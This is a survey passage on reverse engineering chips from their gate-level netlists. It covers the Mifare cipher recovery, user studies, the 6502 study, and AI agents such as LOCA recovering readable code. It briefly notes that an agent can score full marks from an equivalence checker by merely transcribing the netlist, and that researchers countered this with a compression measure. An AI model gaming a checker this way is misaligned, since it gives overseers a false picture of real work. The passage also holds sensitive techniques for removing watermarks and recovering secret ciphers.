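People who wanted to read only a small part of a chip have also done it with much simpler tools. The Mifare Classic is a radio chip used in access cards and public transport tickets, including London's Oyster card. Its maker had sold more than a billion and kept the encryption algorithm secret. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* describes how Nohl, Evans and colleagues recovered the algorithm. They dissolved the plastic cards in acetone, polished the chip down layer by layer and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope.

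The photographs showed several thousand gates, but only about 70 types. Once the team had marked an example of each type, a program found all the others in less than ten minutes. They did not try to read the whole circuit, and told the Chaos Computer Club (2007) that even this tiny chip was too large to analyze entirely. The cipher used a 48-bit key, so they knew it needed a register of at least 48 bits and a number of XOR gates, and they found these in one corner. The cryptographic part took up the area of about 400 simple gates.

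Nohl and colleagues traced the wires in this corner by hand, which was laborious and led to mistakes. They could find the mistakes partly because they knew what a cipher should look like. For example, a well-designed building block outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so they suspected a mistake in any block that didn't. They also say the cipher was particularly easy to reconstruct because it was highly structured. At its centre is a 48-bit shift register, a row of flip-flops, each passing its bit to the next at every clock tick.

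The team still did not know which data entered the cipher, or in what order, because they had not read the control logic. They add that even with complete knowledge of the hardware, they would still have needed to know what data the memory cells contained. They got the missing information by communicating with real cards, changing bits of the key and of the card's identity number, and noting which combinations the system still accepted.

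Both teams therefore bypassed the control logic by observing a working device. Nohl and colleagues also had a narrower goal, and their expectations were specific enough to guide the search.

### Timing people on the same task

Two case studies cannot separate the difficulty of a circuit from the skill of its readers. Controlled studies are rare because most professional reverse engineers work for government agencies or a few specialized companies, and researchers can seldom recruit them. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2020) trained students instead. From 22 volunteers on a 14-week course, the researchers selected eight who had scored above 95% on the practice tasks.

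Each student received a flattened netlist of 4,653 components and was asked to remove a hidden watermark, a pattern that lets a designer prove that somebody has copied a circuit. Only 54 of the components were related to the watermark. The students had analysis software, examples of useful code and the original paper on the watermarking method, but had to work out for themselves how to find and remove the watermark.

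All eight students succeeded, taking between 169 and 398 minutes, with an average of 254. An expert with five years of experience took 162 minutes, only seven minutes less than the fastest student. On average, the students spent 12% of their time finding components that might belong to the watermark, 58% checking which of them did, and 30% removing it.

Becker and colleagues compared the fastest student with the slowest, who spent over an hour on a problem of reading out data that the fastest solved in ten minutes. The fastest had divided the problem into smaller ones early and reused the solution to the first. Better programming does not explain the difference, since fewer than half of the fastest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, compared with 73% of the slowest student's. The study covered eight selected students and one expert, so it can suggest reasons for the difference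 but not establish them.

The netlist was almost as large as the iPhone chip's, but people with one semester of training finished in an afternoon. They had a description of what they were looking for and could ignore nearly 99% of the circuit. So the number of gates alone is a poor guide to the effort.

To study more people, researchers have to use much smaller circuits. In *REVERSIM*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2023) present the software behind the switch-and-light-bulb puzzles that Walendy and colleagues used in their eye-tracking study. Becker's team gave twelve of these puzzles to 109 people who knew very little about circuits, and 99 completed the study. The results below come from the 73 who had time to attempt all twelve.

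| Type of circuit | Solved at the first attempt | Median time to a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 74–84% | 22–23 seconds |
| Two outputs | 25–66% | 81–124 seconds |
| Three outputs | 23–36% | 153–210 seconds |
| Two outputs, one gate disguised or hidden | 19–34% | 123–170 seconds |

People needed about seven to nine times as long for puzzles with three outputs as for those with one, although every puzzle had three switches and so a truth table of eight rows. The circuits with more outputs also had more gates. Success varied widely even among the four ordinary puzzles with two outputs, and Becker and colleagues suspect that layout, the number of connections and the types of gate also matter.

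A further 47 people with some relevant experience did better overall than the novices. Their lead was largest on the hardest of the three-output circuits and shrank when a gate was disguised or hidden. The researchers suggest that experienced people rely on familiar patterns, which can mislead them when a circuit is unusual. This is speculation, but if it is right, experience could also mislead people reading circuits that no engineer designed.

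Solving a puzzle means finding a switch setting, which is a much smaller achievement than explaining a circuit. Becker and colleagues asked 14 hardware reverse engineers from universities, companies and government agencies how realistic the puzzles were. Most recognized their own way of working, such as tracing backwards from an output. Some pointed out that real netlists have up to millions of gates, and that they would first use scripts to narrow the problem down. They thought the puzzles resembled the manual analysis that remains after that. The study therefore measures a real part of the work, but not how an analyst decides where to look.

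### Neuroscience on a processor that engineers understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, as if it were a brain, without the usual tools of hardware analysis. Other people had already photographed the chip and reconstructed all the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the electronic switches from which gates are made. A simulation of these transistors could run three old video games and gave the researchers the voltage on every wire.

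Jonas and Kording knew in advance what a good explanation would look like. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. They tested whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to anything like this description.

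Neuroscientists sometimes damage part of a brain to see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip, disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, while another 1,565 made no difference. The loss of any one of 186 others stopped exactly one game. A naive researcher might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to need during start-up and the others did not.

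Neuroscientists also look for cells whose activity follows something in the outside world. A few transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but none of those the researchers examined had a direct role in setting it. When the researchers averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation and were little help in working out how information moved through the chip.

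Some methods found real structure. An analysis of the wiring identified the transistors that store data and others that mostly invert a signal. A statistical test measured whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A third method summarized the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, some of which closely followed the processor's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Together, these findings still fell short of the description an engineering student would give of the processor's instructions, registers and arithmetic unit.

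The study attracted a lot of attention. According to the commentary *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), The Economist called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover. Neuroscientists were divided. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners said they had once had the same idea, while others accused him of attacking a straw man and taking the analogy much too far. Benster later revisited the article in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* and still called it controversial.

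Jonas and Kording accept part of this criticism. They describe their use of the methods as naive and advise scepticism about generalizing from processors to brains. They also blame the experiment, because each game exercised many functions at once. They say disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the processor was running.

Whether a processor resembles a brain does not affect what the 6502 study shows about the legibility of circuits, because the object of study was a circuit. The charge that the study attacked a straw man is more relevant, since no professional netlist analyst would begin with correlations. Klix and colleagues also had a complete simulation and realistic inputs, but they first searched the wiring for adders and registers, and they recovered an algorithm. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders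 too, had they known that the processor contained any. The 6502 study is therefore weak evidence that a known circuit is hard to read by every method, but better evidence that complete data and general-purpose statistics are not enough to read one. This should caution anyone who hopes to understand a circuit mainly by measuring its activity or switching off parts.

### Effort at larger scale

All these circuits are small. Leander, Paar and colleagues, in *HAWKEYE*, note that today's chips commonly have at least a few hundred thousand gates, and those in phones and laptops often have hundreds of millions. They think the kind of manual work that succeeded on the Mifare cipher is infeasible for such chips.

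The cases with reported times show that people don't read gates at a stable rate, so estimating the time for one chip from another's gate count is unreliable. For example, one of the netlists that Leander and colleagues analyzed, from a security chip, has 424,341 gates, 84 times as many as the iPhone chip. If the iPhone chip had taken three months, the same rate would give 21 years for the security chip.

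| Circuit | Size | What the readers had to start with | Goal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7 chip | 5,046 gates | The chip's general purpose and connections | The main algorithm | Months, including tool-building |
| Hilbert transformer | About 1,000 gates | Finished tools, test inputs and the original design for checking | The whole function | A few days |
| Netlist with watermark | 4,653 components | Training, tools and a description of the watermark | Removing the watermark | 162–398 minutes |

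The cases differ in too many ways to yield a time per gate. A large chip may contain many copies of the same part, which an analyst needs to understand only once, and later projects can reuse earlier tools. But more parts can interact in more ways, and processors were harder than signal-processing circuits even at a modest size.

The cases do support the narrower conclusion that finding something specific can still take little time as a circuit grows, if the analyst can describe it well enough for a program to search for it. Leander and colleagues located all the major ciphers among those 424,341 gates in 44.3 seconds by searching for a feature that such ciphers share, the repeated application of the same operation to the same register. Their program does not show what the rest of the chip does. There is no record of comparable success at reading a whole circuit of that size. AI agents may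 change this, but they are a recent tool.

The iPhone chip took months because it was a first attempt by a team that had to build its own equipment. A small circuit could take less time, and a large one may take far more. The team's shortcut for the control logic will also become less dependable as circuits grow, because the more flip-flops a circuit has, the smaller the share of its possible states that a recording of fixed length can cover.

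## How far algorithms and AI agents shorten the work

In November 2026, researchers reported that AI agents had turned netlists of up to several hundred gates into readable, proven code for less than a dollar each. The second premise, that experts need months to read a circuit, may therefore have reflected the available tools more than any property of gates.

*SoK* divides netlist analysis into four steps, so the effect of algorithms and AI agents can be checked for each one. Partitioning sorts gates and flip-flops into groups. Module identification works out what each group does, such as addition. Algorithmic recovery combines the modules with the control logic into a description of the whole computation. Sensemaking interprets that description in its setting, for example as the controller of a vibration motor. Before language models arrived, algorithms had made the most progress on the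 first two steps.

### Grouping flip-flops into registers

*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) presents DANA, a program that finds registers in a flattened netlist. Designers move data in whole words, so the bits of one word usually come from the same registers, go to the same registers and share the same control signals. DANA relies on this regularity to find the registers.

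DANA keeps only the flip-flops and draws an arrow from one to another wherever a signal can travel between them without passing through a third. It ignores what the gates compute. It also merges duplicated control logic. Each flip-flop starts in its own group, and nine procedures then merge or split the groups. For example, one merges groups that receive data from the same groups, and another merges groups that share control signals.

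Each procedure can build on the results of the others. Suppose a circuit copies an eight-bit reading into a second register, which shares its control signals with several other registers. Grouping flip-flops by control signals alone would put all these registers together. Grouping them by shared sources does not help at first, because each flip-flop in the second register receives its bit from a different flip-flop in the first. But once DANA has grouped the first register, all eight flip-flops in the second have the same source, which distinguishes them from those in the other registers.

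Any single procedure can group flip-flops incorrectly, so DANA runs every sequence of two procedures and compares the results. It keeps the groups that appear in many of them, preferring choices that leave few flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. The next round starts from this new grouping, and the program stops when a grouping recurs.

Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open-source designs, each synthesized once for an FPGA and once for a custom chip. They scored DANA's groups of flip-flops against the original register names, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was at least 0.90 for 13 of the 18 netlists, and for 16 of them when the analyst told DANA which word sizes to expect. The largest netlist, the OpenTitan security chip with 22,134 flip-flops, took 156 seconds.

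Some of the lower scores came from registers that behave alike. In a circuit for the cipher DES, DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group. It separated them correctly when given the expected register sizes. On OpenTitan, Albartus and colleagues located the encryption and hashing units from the sizes and connections of the registers, without examining any gates, though they needed public documents to know which ciphers to look for.

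### Matching blocks to a library

Once an analyst knows some of the words, the gates between them are good candidates for modules. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, extracted these blocks of gates and compared them with a library of common operations. Their method relies on the fact that designers usually build circuits from a small set of operations on whole words, such as addition, subtraction and shifting.

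A block rarely matches a library entry directly, because it usually has extra inputs that select what it does. In the heater circuit, the gates between `reading`, the old `total` and the new `total` have n7 as an extra input. They add only while n7 is 1, and otherwise output zero. The program therefore asks a solver whether some setting of the extra inputs makes the block behave like the library's adder for all values of the words:

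∃Y ∀X: C(X, Y) = L(X)

Here C is the unknown block, L the library operation, X the words and Y the extra inputs. The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". For the heater, the solver would find that n7 = 1 works. This identifies the adder and shows that n7 is a control signal, which was not clear from the AND gate alone. Because the solver compares functions rather than patterns of gates, an adder made of NAND gates would also match. Questions of this form are hard in the worst case, but a solver can often answer them for the blocks in real designs. In a small processor, for example, the program found one block that added, subtracted, rotated or negated eight-bit numbers, depending on its extra inputs.

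The program uses a different test to find counters among the flip-flops. In binary counting, a digit flips exactly when all lower digits are 1, as in the step from 0111 to 1000. The program first looks for groups of flip-flops in which each one receives signals from itself and from the flip-flops for all lower digits. A solver then checks that they flip at the right times and that the same conditions reset or pause all of them.

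Across eight netlists, these methods identified between 45% and 93% of the gates without human help. On a much larger chip, with more than 375,000 elements, they covered 68% of the gates that remained after simplification. Subramanyan and colleagues did not expect to reach 100%, because they targeted only the parts that process data, which are regular, unlike control logic. Their program also could not determine the bit order of memories, and it could determine the bit order of ordinary registers only in some cases.

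### Why people still did the later steps

Partitioning and module identification took minutes on some large chips long before 2026, while whole analyses still took months. Researchers had mostly worked on these early steps, and *SoK* found that they rarely tried to combine control logic with data processing into one algorithm. Sensemaking was largely unexplored, and the only proposed method was to ask a human expert, as Klix and colleagues did.

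Many of the methods also depend on conditions that seldom hold outside tests. Almost all assume an error-free netlist, but recovering a netlist from photographs regularly introduces errors. Some assume that the module boundaries are already known, or that synthesis has not merged logic across them. A method that works under these conditions may still leave an analyst with a lot to do by hand.

Progress was also slow because researchers often had to start again when they could not build on earlier results. *SoK* covers 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, which came with only 30 sets of published code or data. *SoK* reproduced the key results of seven sets, and gave up on a set only after at least six hours of work. This does not mean that the other results were wrong. Only 18 papers had results that could be tested with working tools, and most failures came from missing netlists, images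 or scoring programs.

HAL is an open-source program for netlist analysis that now includes DANA, a search for arithmetic, a method for passing bit order from one word to the next, and a simulator. Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) write in *HAL* that they know of no other publicly maintained tool for netlist reverse engineering and no commercial equivalent. They think neither DANA nor the iPhone study would have been feasible in a reasonable time without the program. Software reverse engineers have several mature tools and a large community of hobbyists, so reading chips was slow partly because few people were doing it in public.

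### Asking a language model for the whole circuit

Researchers have used language models to attempt several steps at once. In *Gate-Breaker*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) gave a model the whole netlist and asked for RTL. They accepted an answer if it passed a simulation with the designers' test inputs, and scored it by its similarity to the original code. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) point out in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* that someone with an unknown chip has neither the test inputs nor the original code.

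A proof that the answer is formally equivalent to the netlist needs neither. However, *HWRE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand unfamiliar hardware, notes that an agent can get full marks from an equivalence checker by transcribing the netlist. When Efe and colleagues reconstructed the Gate-Breaker prompts and gave them to a small model, 43 of the 46 answers that they could prove correct were still close to lists of gates.

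They therefore added a measure of compression, R, which counts the Boolean operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT) in the answer and in the netlist:

R = 1 − (operators in the answer) / (operators in the netlist)

A transcript of the 32-bit adder has 160 Boolean operators, one for each gate, so R is 0. The line `s = a + b` has none, because a plus sign does not count as a Boolean operator, so R is 100%. Efe and colleagues count an answer as a success if it is proven equivalent and R is above 60%, which for this adder means fewer than 64 operators.

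R is a rough proxy for legibility. A truth table written as a list of cases contains no Boolean operators, so listing the full adder's eight rows would also score 100% without mentioning addition. Efe and colleagues checked for this and found that cases, table entries and similar constructs in the proven answers amounted to at most 9% of the netlist's gates. Counting every kind of operator left their main result almost unchanged. They also did not tell the models about R or the threshold, so the models could not aim for a high score.

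### Dividing the circuit before reading it

Their own system, LOCA, first divides the netlist into pieces. It groups related flip-flops with the same kind of structural analysis that DANA uses, then collects all the gates that determine each group's next value. The piece for the heater's `total` would contain the adder and the AND gates that reset `total`. Pieces may overlap, and LOCA splits any piece with more than 600 gates.

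A separate AI agent rewrites each piece as compact RTL without seeing the rest of the circuit. A checker, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, then either proves the rewrite equivalent to the original gates or returns an input for which they differ. After three failed attempts, LOCA keeps the original gates for that piece, so a wrong rewrite never enters the result.

The checker normally lets the registers that feed a piece take any value. This keeps each proof small, but it can reject good code. For example, a circuit may store four states in four flip-flops, exactly one of which is 1 at any time. Code that relies on this may differ from the gates on patterns like 1111, which the circuit never reaches. In these cases the checker compares the code and the gates over sequences of steps from the reset state.

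More agents then combine the pieces, remove repeated logic and simplify the result, with a new proof after every change. The last proof compares the complete RTL with the original netlist.

Efe and colleagues tested 21 combinations of a model and a design, using Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of them, while giving the model the whole netlist succeeded on 6. LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 individual runs, and the standard whole-netlist prompt succeeded in 7 of 152. The median cost with Haiku, the cheapest model, was below one dollar.

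LOCA makes many calls to a model, which could explain some of this advantage. But when Efe and colleagues gave a single Haiku agent the whole netlist, the same checker and a similar budget, it succeeded in only 3 of 21 sessions. The gap was smaller on five designs that they had held out while developing the system, where Sonnet succeeded in 13 of 15 runs with LOCA and in 36 of 50 replies without it. Stronger models thus need less help dividing a circuit, at least at around 600 gates.

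Standard synthesis tools could not produce code as compact as LOCA's. On five designs, the most compact code the tools produced had 2.3 to 9.9 times as many operators as the designer's own. Where LOCA succeeded on these designs, its code had at most 39% as many operators as the tools' version.

### What makes a netlist readable to a model

To test whether LOCA succeeds just because its pieces are smaller than the whole circuit, Efe and colleagues divided two designs of about 900 and 1,200 gates in other ways and gave the pieces to Sonnet. When they divided the designs by wiring density into pieces of similar size, Sonnet's answers were close to lists of gates. Two other methods of this kind produced no success in twelve runs, although the checker proved every answer correct. Handling each flip-flop separately, which they tested only on the smaller design, removed between a third and a half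 of the operators. A version of the method that grouped the flip-flops and worked through the pieces one after another succeeded in eight of nine runs.

The heater example suggests why. All the gates behind `total` can be described together briefly, as adding the reading while heating and otherwise resetting. A piece with three of the adder's columns, half of the comparison with the limit and part of the safety module also has a function, and an agent can copy it correctly, but it has no short description. The experiment covers only two designs and one model, but it supports the first premise, since the agents knew exactly what every gate in each piece was and could use that knowledge only when the boundaries were right.

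How a circuit stores its values also matters. A counter that steps through four values can store them as 00, 01, 10 and 11, or as 00, 01, 11 and 10, and a user would notice no difference. Efe and colleagues changed the encoding of the registers in a 520-gate audio interface without changing its behaviour. Haiku had recovered the original from the whole netlist in 10 of 10 replies, but recovered the new version in only 1 of 10. LOCA still succeeded in all five runs.

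The audio interface is a public design, but memory does not explain this drop. When the researchers changed the interface's behaviour in four places, so that recalling the public code would not help, Haiku again succeeded in all ten attempts. They conclude that Haiku relied on repeated structure in the registers. Memory probably did help Sonnet with a public serial interface, which it recovered in four of five replies. After a similar change to that interface, Sonnet returned only copies of the gates.

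The number of gates was a poor guide to difficulty for the agents too, as a selection of results for LOCA's final version shows.

| Design | Gates | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b09, a small controller | 105 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| b10, a small controller | 111 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Queue with 16 entries | 486 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 | not run |
| Serial interface | 882 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
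| b11, a controller | 1,235 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | not run |
| DES cipher | 3,375 | not run | 0 of 3 | not run |
| Serial bus controller | 4,909 | not run | 1 of 4 | not run |

The design b10 has an eighth as many gates as the serial interface, yet two of the three models failed on it. Their pieces overlapped, and they then failed to remove the duplicated logic. GPT-6.1-sol did remove it, cutting the number of operators by 96%. The failures on b10 therefore depended on the model and the procedure as well as on the circuit.

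### Whether the recovered code is easier to use

Compact code is not necessarily clear, so Efe and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about it. They took 42 proven versions of b09, ranging from the bare netlist to the designer's own code, and removed the names. Haiku answered 19 questions about the circuit's behaviour, and a simulation checked the answers. Haiku got 44% right for versions with R below 20%, and 82% to 87% for those with R of 40% or more. All the versions compute the same function, so the difference came from how each one was written.

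The designer's code scored 79%, slightly less than the compact recovered versions. So code reconstructed by an agent can be about as useful for prediction as the original, at least to another agent. Recovered code also helped with changes to two other designs. Haiku made a small modification correctly in all 10 attempts when it started from recovered code, and in 7 of 10 when it started from gates.

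The comprehension test used one small design and one model. No people took part in either test, although legibility concerns what a person can follow. People would probably prefer a few lines of arithmetic to hundreds of gates, but a model can track far more unnamed signals at once than a person can, so the size of the benefit may differ for people.

LOCA also works under narrower conditions than analysts usually face. It requires a netlist with known gate functions, a single clock and, in the tests, known starting values. Its reliance on proofs about whole circuits limits the size it can handle. An earlier version recovered part of an old Intel processor, with 20,794 gates, in one of two runs, at a median cost of about $25. The recovery needed a script to reorder the declarations in the finished code.

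### Large circuits with short descriptions

Size matters much less for pure arithmetic. The system in *RTLREX* works on circuits without flip-flops, and so avoids states and timing altogether. A language model chooses among specialized tools, which run experiments on the circuit and fit formulas of this form to the results:

y = (c0 + c1·t1 + c2·t2 + …) mod 2^w

Each t is an input word, the square of one, or the product of two. Each c is an unknown integer, and w is the number of output bits. Setting all inputs to zero gives c0. Varying one word at a time then separates linear terms from higher powers, and varying two together reveals products.

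If no formula fits, the model chooses the next test. In one circuit, an intermediate sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The model inferred that the circuit stores the sum as a signed ten-bit number, which cannot exceed 511. It corrected its code, and the checker proved the new version equivalent.

RTLREX recovered word-level code for all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest. Two earlier programs without language models recovered it for 23 and 26. The largest netlist has 830 input bits and 91,584 gates, 18 times as many as the iPhone chip, but it computes a sum of 13 products and can be described in a few lines. The contest circuits are favourable cases, however, because they consist of arithmetic and comparisons, and the boundaries of their input and output words are known.

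A second test started from 100 complete truth tables with 8 to 16 input bits. RTLREX produced correct code for all of them, in three minutes on average. For 80 it found a word-level description, such as a multiplication, a square root or the exponential function in a 16-bit number format. For the other 20 it found only Boolean formulas, even though it had the output for every possible input and could prove its answer correct. A better tool might find word-level descriptions for some of these, or none may exist.

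The specialized tools improved reliability more than readability. Without them, the same model gave correct answers for 81 of the truth tables, and 74 of those answers were at word level. The general-purpose model therefore already contained much of the knowledge needed to recognize a function.

### Recovering a circuit from its pins

Seeing the gates helps these agents a great deal, as a test that withholds them makes clearer. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let agents send signals to the pins of a simulated chip and observe the outputs, and gave them six hours to build a netlist with the same behaviour. The 18 chips included processors, image decoders and network controllers, and had between 3,700 and 619,200 components each.

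Six models made 432 attempts. When the pins had no meaningful names, 12.0% of the attempts passed every hidden test, compared with 14.8% when the agents knew the chip's purpose and the role of each pin. The two best models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed between 33% and 44% of the time.

Names had a larger effect on partial success. The average share of test cases passed, weighted by their length, rose from 24.6% to 30.9%, and for a memory controller it rose by 39 percentage points. With names, an agent could begin with meaningful requests instead of first experimenting to find out which pins set the length of a transfer. This fits Wentworth's point about labels, although the names of the external pins did not show how the chip worked inside.

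Sixteen attempts scored above 99% but still failed. They included all four of GPT-6-Astra's attempts at a network controller, each of which got the same kind of rare reply wrong. The agents could have sent every hidden test signal themselves, but Gou and colleagues found that they tended to repeat ordinary transactions, which agreed with their model of the chip, and seldom tried the interruptions and conflicts that would have exposed the model's mistakes.

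These results are not directly comparable with LOCA's, because the chips are larger and the agents had to submit gates instead of readable code. But they illustrate an advantage of having the netlist. An agent working from the pins cannot tell whether it has missed a case, whereas LOCA's checker covers all input sequences.

### How much of the months was due to the gates

None of these experiments repeated the iPhone study, so we can't say exactly how much of its manual work can now be automated, but most of that work has an automatic counterpart. Guided symbolic execution replaces most of the tracing. For a few cents or dollars, LOCA does work similar to the analysts' manual grouping on circuits of hundreds of gates. The largest circuit that LOCA's final version recovered has almost as many gates as the iPhone chip. LOCA succeeded on that circuit in only one of four runs, but the checker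 and R show which run succeeded, so an analyst can keep trying.

The second premise, as a claim about time, therefore no longer holds for small designed circuits with one clock and a clean netlist. The work took months largely because of the labour involved and the lack of tools. *HWRE-Bench* reports a similar impression, based on anecdotal evidence, that the cost of reverse engineering is collapsing. No comparable result exists yet for chips with hundreds of thousands of gates and complicated control logic.

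Some of the difficulty came from the gates themselves. LOCA's agents failed when the circuit was divided without regard to its multi-bit words. A harmless change of encoding made a readable circuit nearly unreadable to a model given the whole circuit. Faster agents can search for a good division with little effort, but they still have to find one.

Even with Apple's source code, the expert in the iPhone study would also have had to work out what the circuit was for. In the code that LOCA recovered from one netlist, the model's signal names, such as `phase` and `shift_en`, describe what a signal does within the circuit but not the circuit's purpose. A current language model might well recognize a motor controller in a finished script, as the expert did, but neither LOCA nor RTLREX tested this.

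All the netlists that LOCA recovered came from RTL, so its success may not extend to trained circuits, which may have no compact word-level description to recover.

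## Why it is hard to say what an unknown circuit does

LOCA's agents could tell whether they had read a circuit correctly because a checker compared their code with the netlist. But a checker can only test an answer that somebody has proposed, and the question "what does this circuit do?" does not specify what counts as an answer. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* that hardware reverse engineering has no formal definition, and that the specification of a complex chip resembles a story. Complexity theory can only measure the difficulty of questions with definite answers, so its results concern narrower questions that a reader would want to settle while working towards an explanation.

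### Four questions with definite answers

The full adder's output u4 is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. This function is small enough that we can answer all four questions by hand.

| Question | Usual name | Answer for u4 | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the output ever be 1? | Satisfiability | Yes, for example when all inputs are 1 | NP-complete |
| Does the circuit agree with another circuit on every input? | Equivalence | Yes, if the other circuit takes a majority vote | coNP-complete |
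| How many inputs set the output to 1? | Counting | Four of the eight | #P-complete |
| Does the circuit contain a known block? | Matching | Yes, for example an XOR and an AND gate with the same two inputs | NP-complete by wiring, coNP-hard by function |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions to NP problems.

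Many safety questions are satisfiability questions. To find out whether a valve can open while the pressure is too high, an engineer can add a gate that outputs 1 in exactly that situation and check whether any input makes it do so. If the circuit has flip-flops, the engineer has to check whether any sequence of inputs leads to that situation, which is harder still.

The hardness of equivalence follows from that of satisfiability in a few lines. Suppose somebody has a fast program that decides whether two circuits agree on all inputs. Given any circuit C, they can compare it with a circuit that always outputs 0. The two circuits agree exactly when C never outputs 1, so the program also solves satisfiability. The translation works in the other direction too. To compare C with another circuit D, connect both to the same inputs and combine their outputs:

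E(x) = C(x) XOR D(x)

The combined circuit E outputs 1 for exactly those inputs on which C and D differ, so C and D are equivalent if no input makes E output 1. Equivalence checkers commonly build E and pass it to a satisfiability solver.

Counting the input combinations that make a circuit output 1 is at least as hard as satisfiability, since the count shows whether there are any, and it can be much harder. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) consider a single neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its binary inputs, plus a constant, is at least zero. One can check whether it ever outputs 1 with a single test, by setting the inputs with positive weights to 1 and the rest to 0. Counting the input combinations that make it output 1 is #P-complete, although a fast program can approximate the count, or find it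 exactly if the weights are small whole numbers.

For circuits in general, random testing gives a good estimate of the share of inputs that set the output to 1. With a billion tests, the estimate will usually be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of the true share. But those tests would almost certainly miss a single exception, such as the one pair of numbers in the altered 32-bit adder.

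Knowing exactly what each gate does is not enough to understand a circuit if the gates are considered separately. Suppose each input of an AND gate is 1 in half of all cases. If the inputs are independent, the gate outputs 1 in a quarter of cases. If they are always equal, it outputs 1 in half of cases, and if they are always opposite, it never outputs 1. The gate's truth table is the same throughout. How often the gate outputs 1 depends on how its inputs are related, and that may depend on every gate behind them.

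### Recognizing a known block

An analyst can search for a block by its wiring or by its function. Searching by wiring means looking for one graph inside another. This problem, called subgraph isomorphism, is NP-complete, but it is hard only when the pattern grows with the circuit. For example, a program can find every copy of a five-gate adder by starting at each gate in turn and following the wires. Azriel and colleagues report that real circuits have enough structure to be searched efficiently, because a program can first label each component by its type and each wire by its number of connections.

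A search by function finds a known block even when synthesis has built it from different gates, but the analyst needs to know which input of the unknown block corresponds to which input of the known one. With eight inputs there are 40,320 possible orders, or more than ten million possibilities if some inputs may be inverted. With sixteen inputs, and allowing for inversion, there are over 10^18.

Azriel and colleagues describe a shortcut for checking whether an unknown block matches a known one when the order of the inputs is unknown, which is to set one input to 1 at a time and record the outputs. Reordering the inputs only reorders the results, so two complex blocks with the same collection of results probably match. Nobody has a shortcut that always works and is always fast. Such a method would also solve satisfiability, the problem of determining whether any input makes a circuit output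 1. It could compare the circuit with a known block that always outputs 0, and the order of the inputs makes no difference in that comparison.

Unknown control inputs make matching even harder, because one must then check whether *some* setting of them works for *all* numbers, as Subramanyan and colleagues did. Yes-or-no problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma two p"), which contains both NP and coNP. Even someone who could check each setting instantly might have to try a great many.

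### A readable circuit with an unpredictable output

A worst-case result means only that each fast method fails on some circuits, and those circuits might be rare. But if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, anyone can generate as many hard-to-analyze circuits as they like.

Suppose pseudorandom generators exist. These are functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can tell from a truly random string. Let G be one that turns 128 bits into 256, and consider a circuit that takes a 128-bit input x and outputs 1 when G(x) = y, for some fixed 256-bit number y.

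If the designer picked a secret code s and set y = G(s), the circuit outputs 1 for the input s. If the designer picked y at random, the circuit almost certainly never outputs 1, because G can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. A reader who could tell from the circuit which the designer did could also tell the output of G from a random string, contrary to the assumption.

A reader may have the complete RTL, with comments, for a circuit made up of a scrambler and a comparison. They can follow any input through it and identify both parts correctly, but they still can't predict whether the output will ever be 1. Better labels or a better division of the gates wouldn't help, and the function would be just as unpredictable if a neural network computed it.

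### An analogue of Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it accepts any input at all. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. A circuit always has a finite truth table, so every such property of its function can be decided, and the question is how long that takes.

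Borchert and Stephan (1996) proposed a counterpart to Rice's theorem for circuits in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*. They considered counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs set the output to 1, such as whether that number is zero, five or odd. They proved that every counting property is UP-hard, except trivial ones, which hold for all counts or for none. UP contains the problems in NP for which every "yes" has exactly one solution that proves it.

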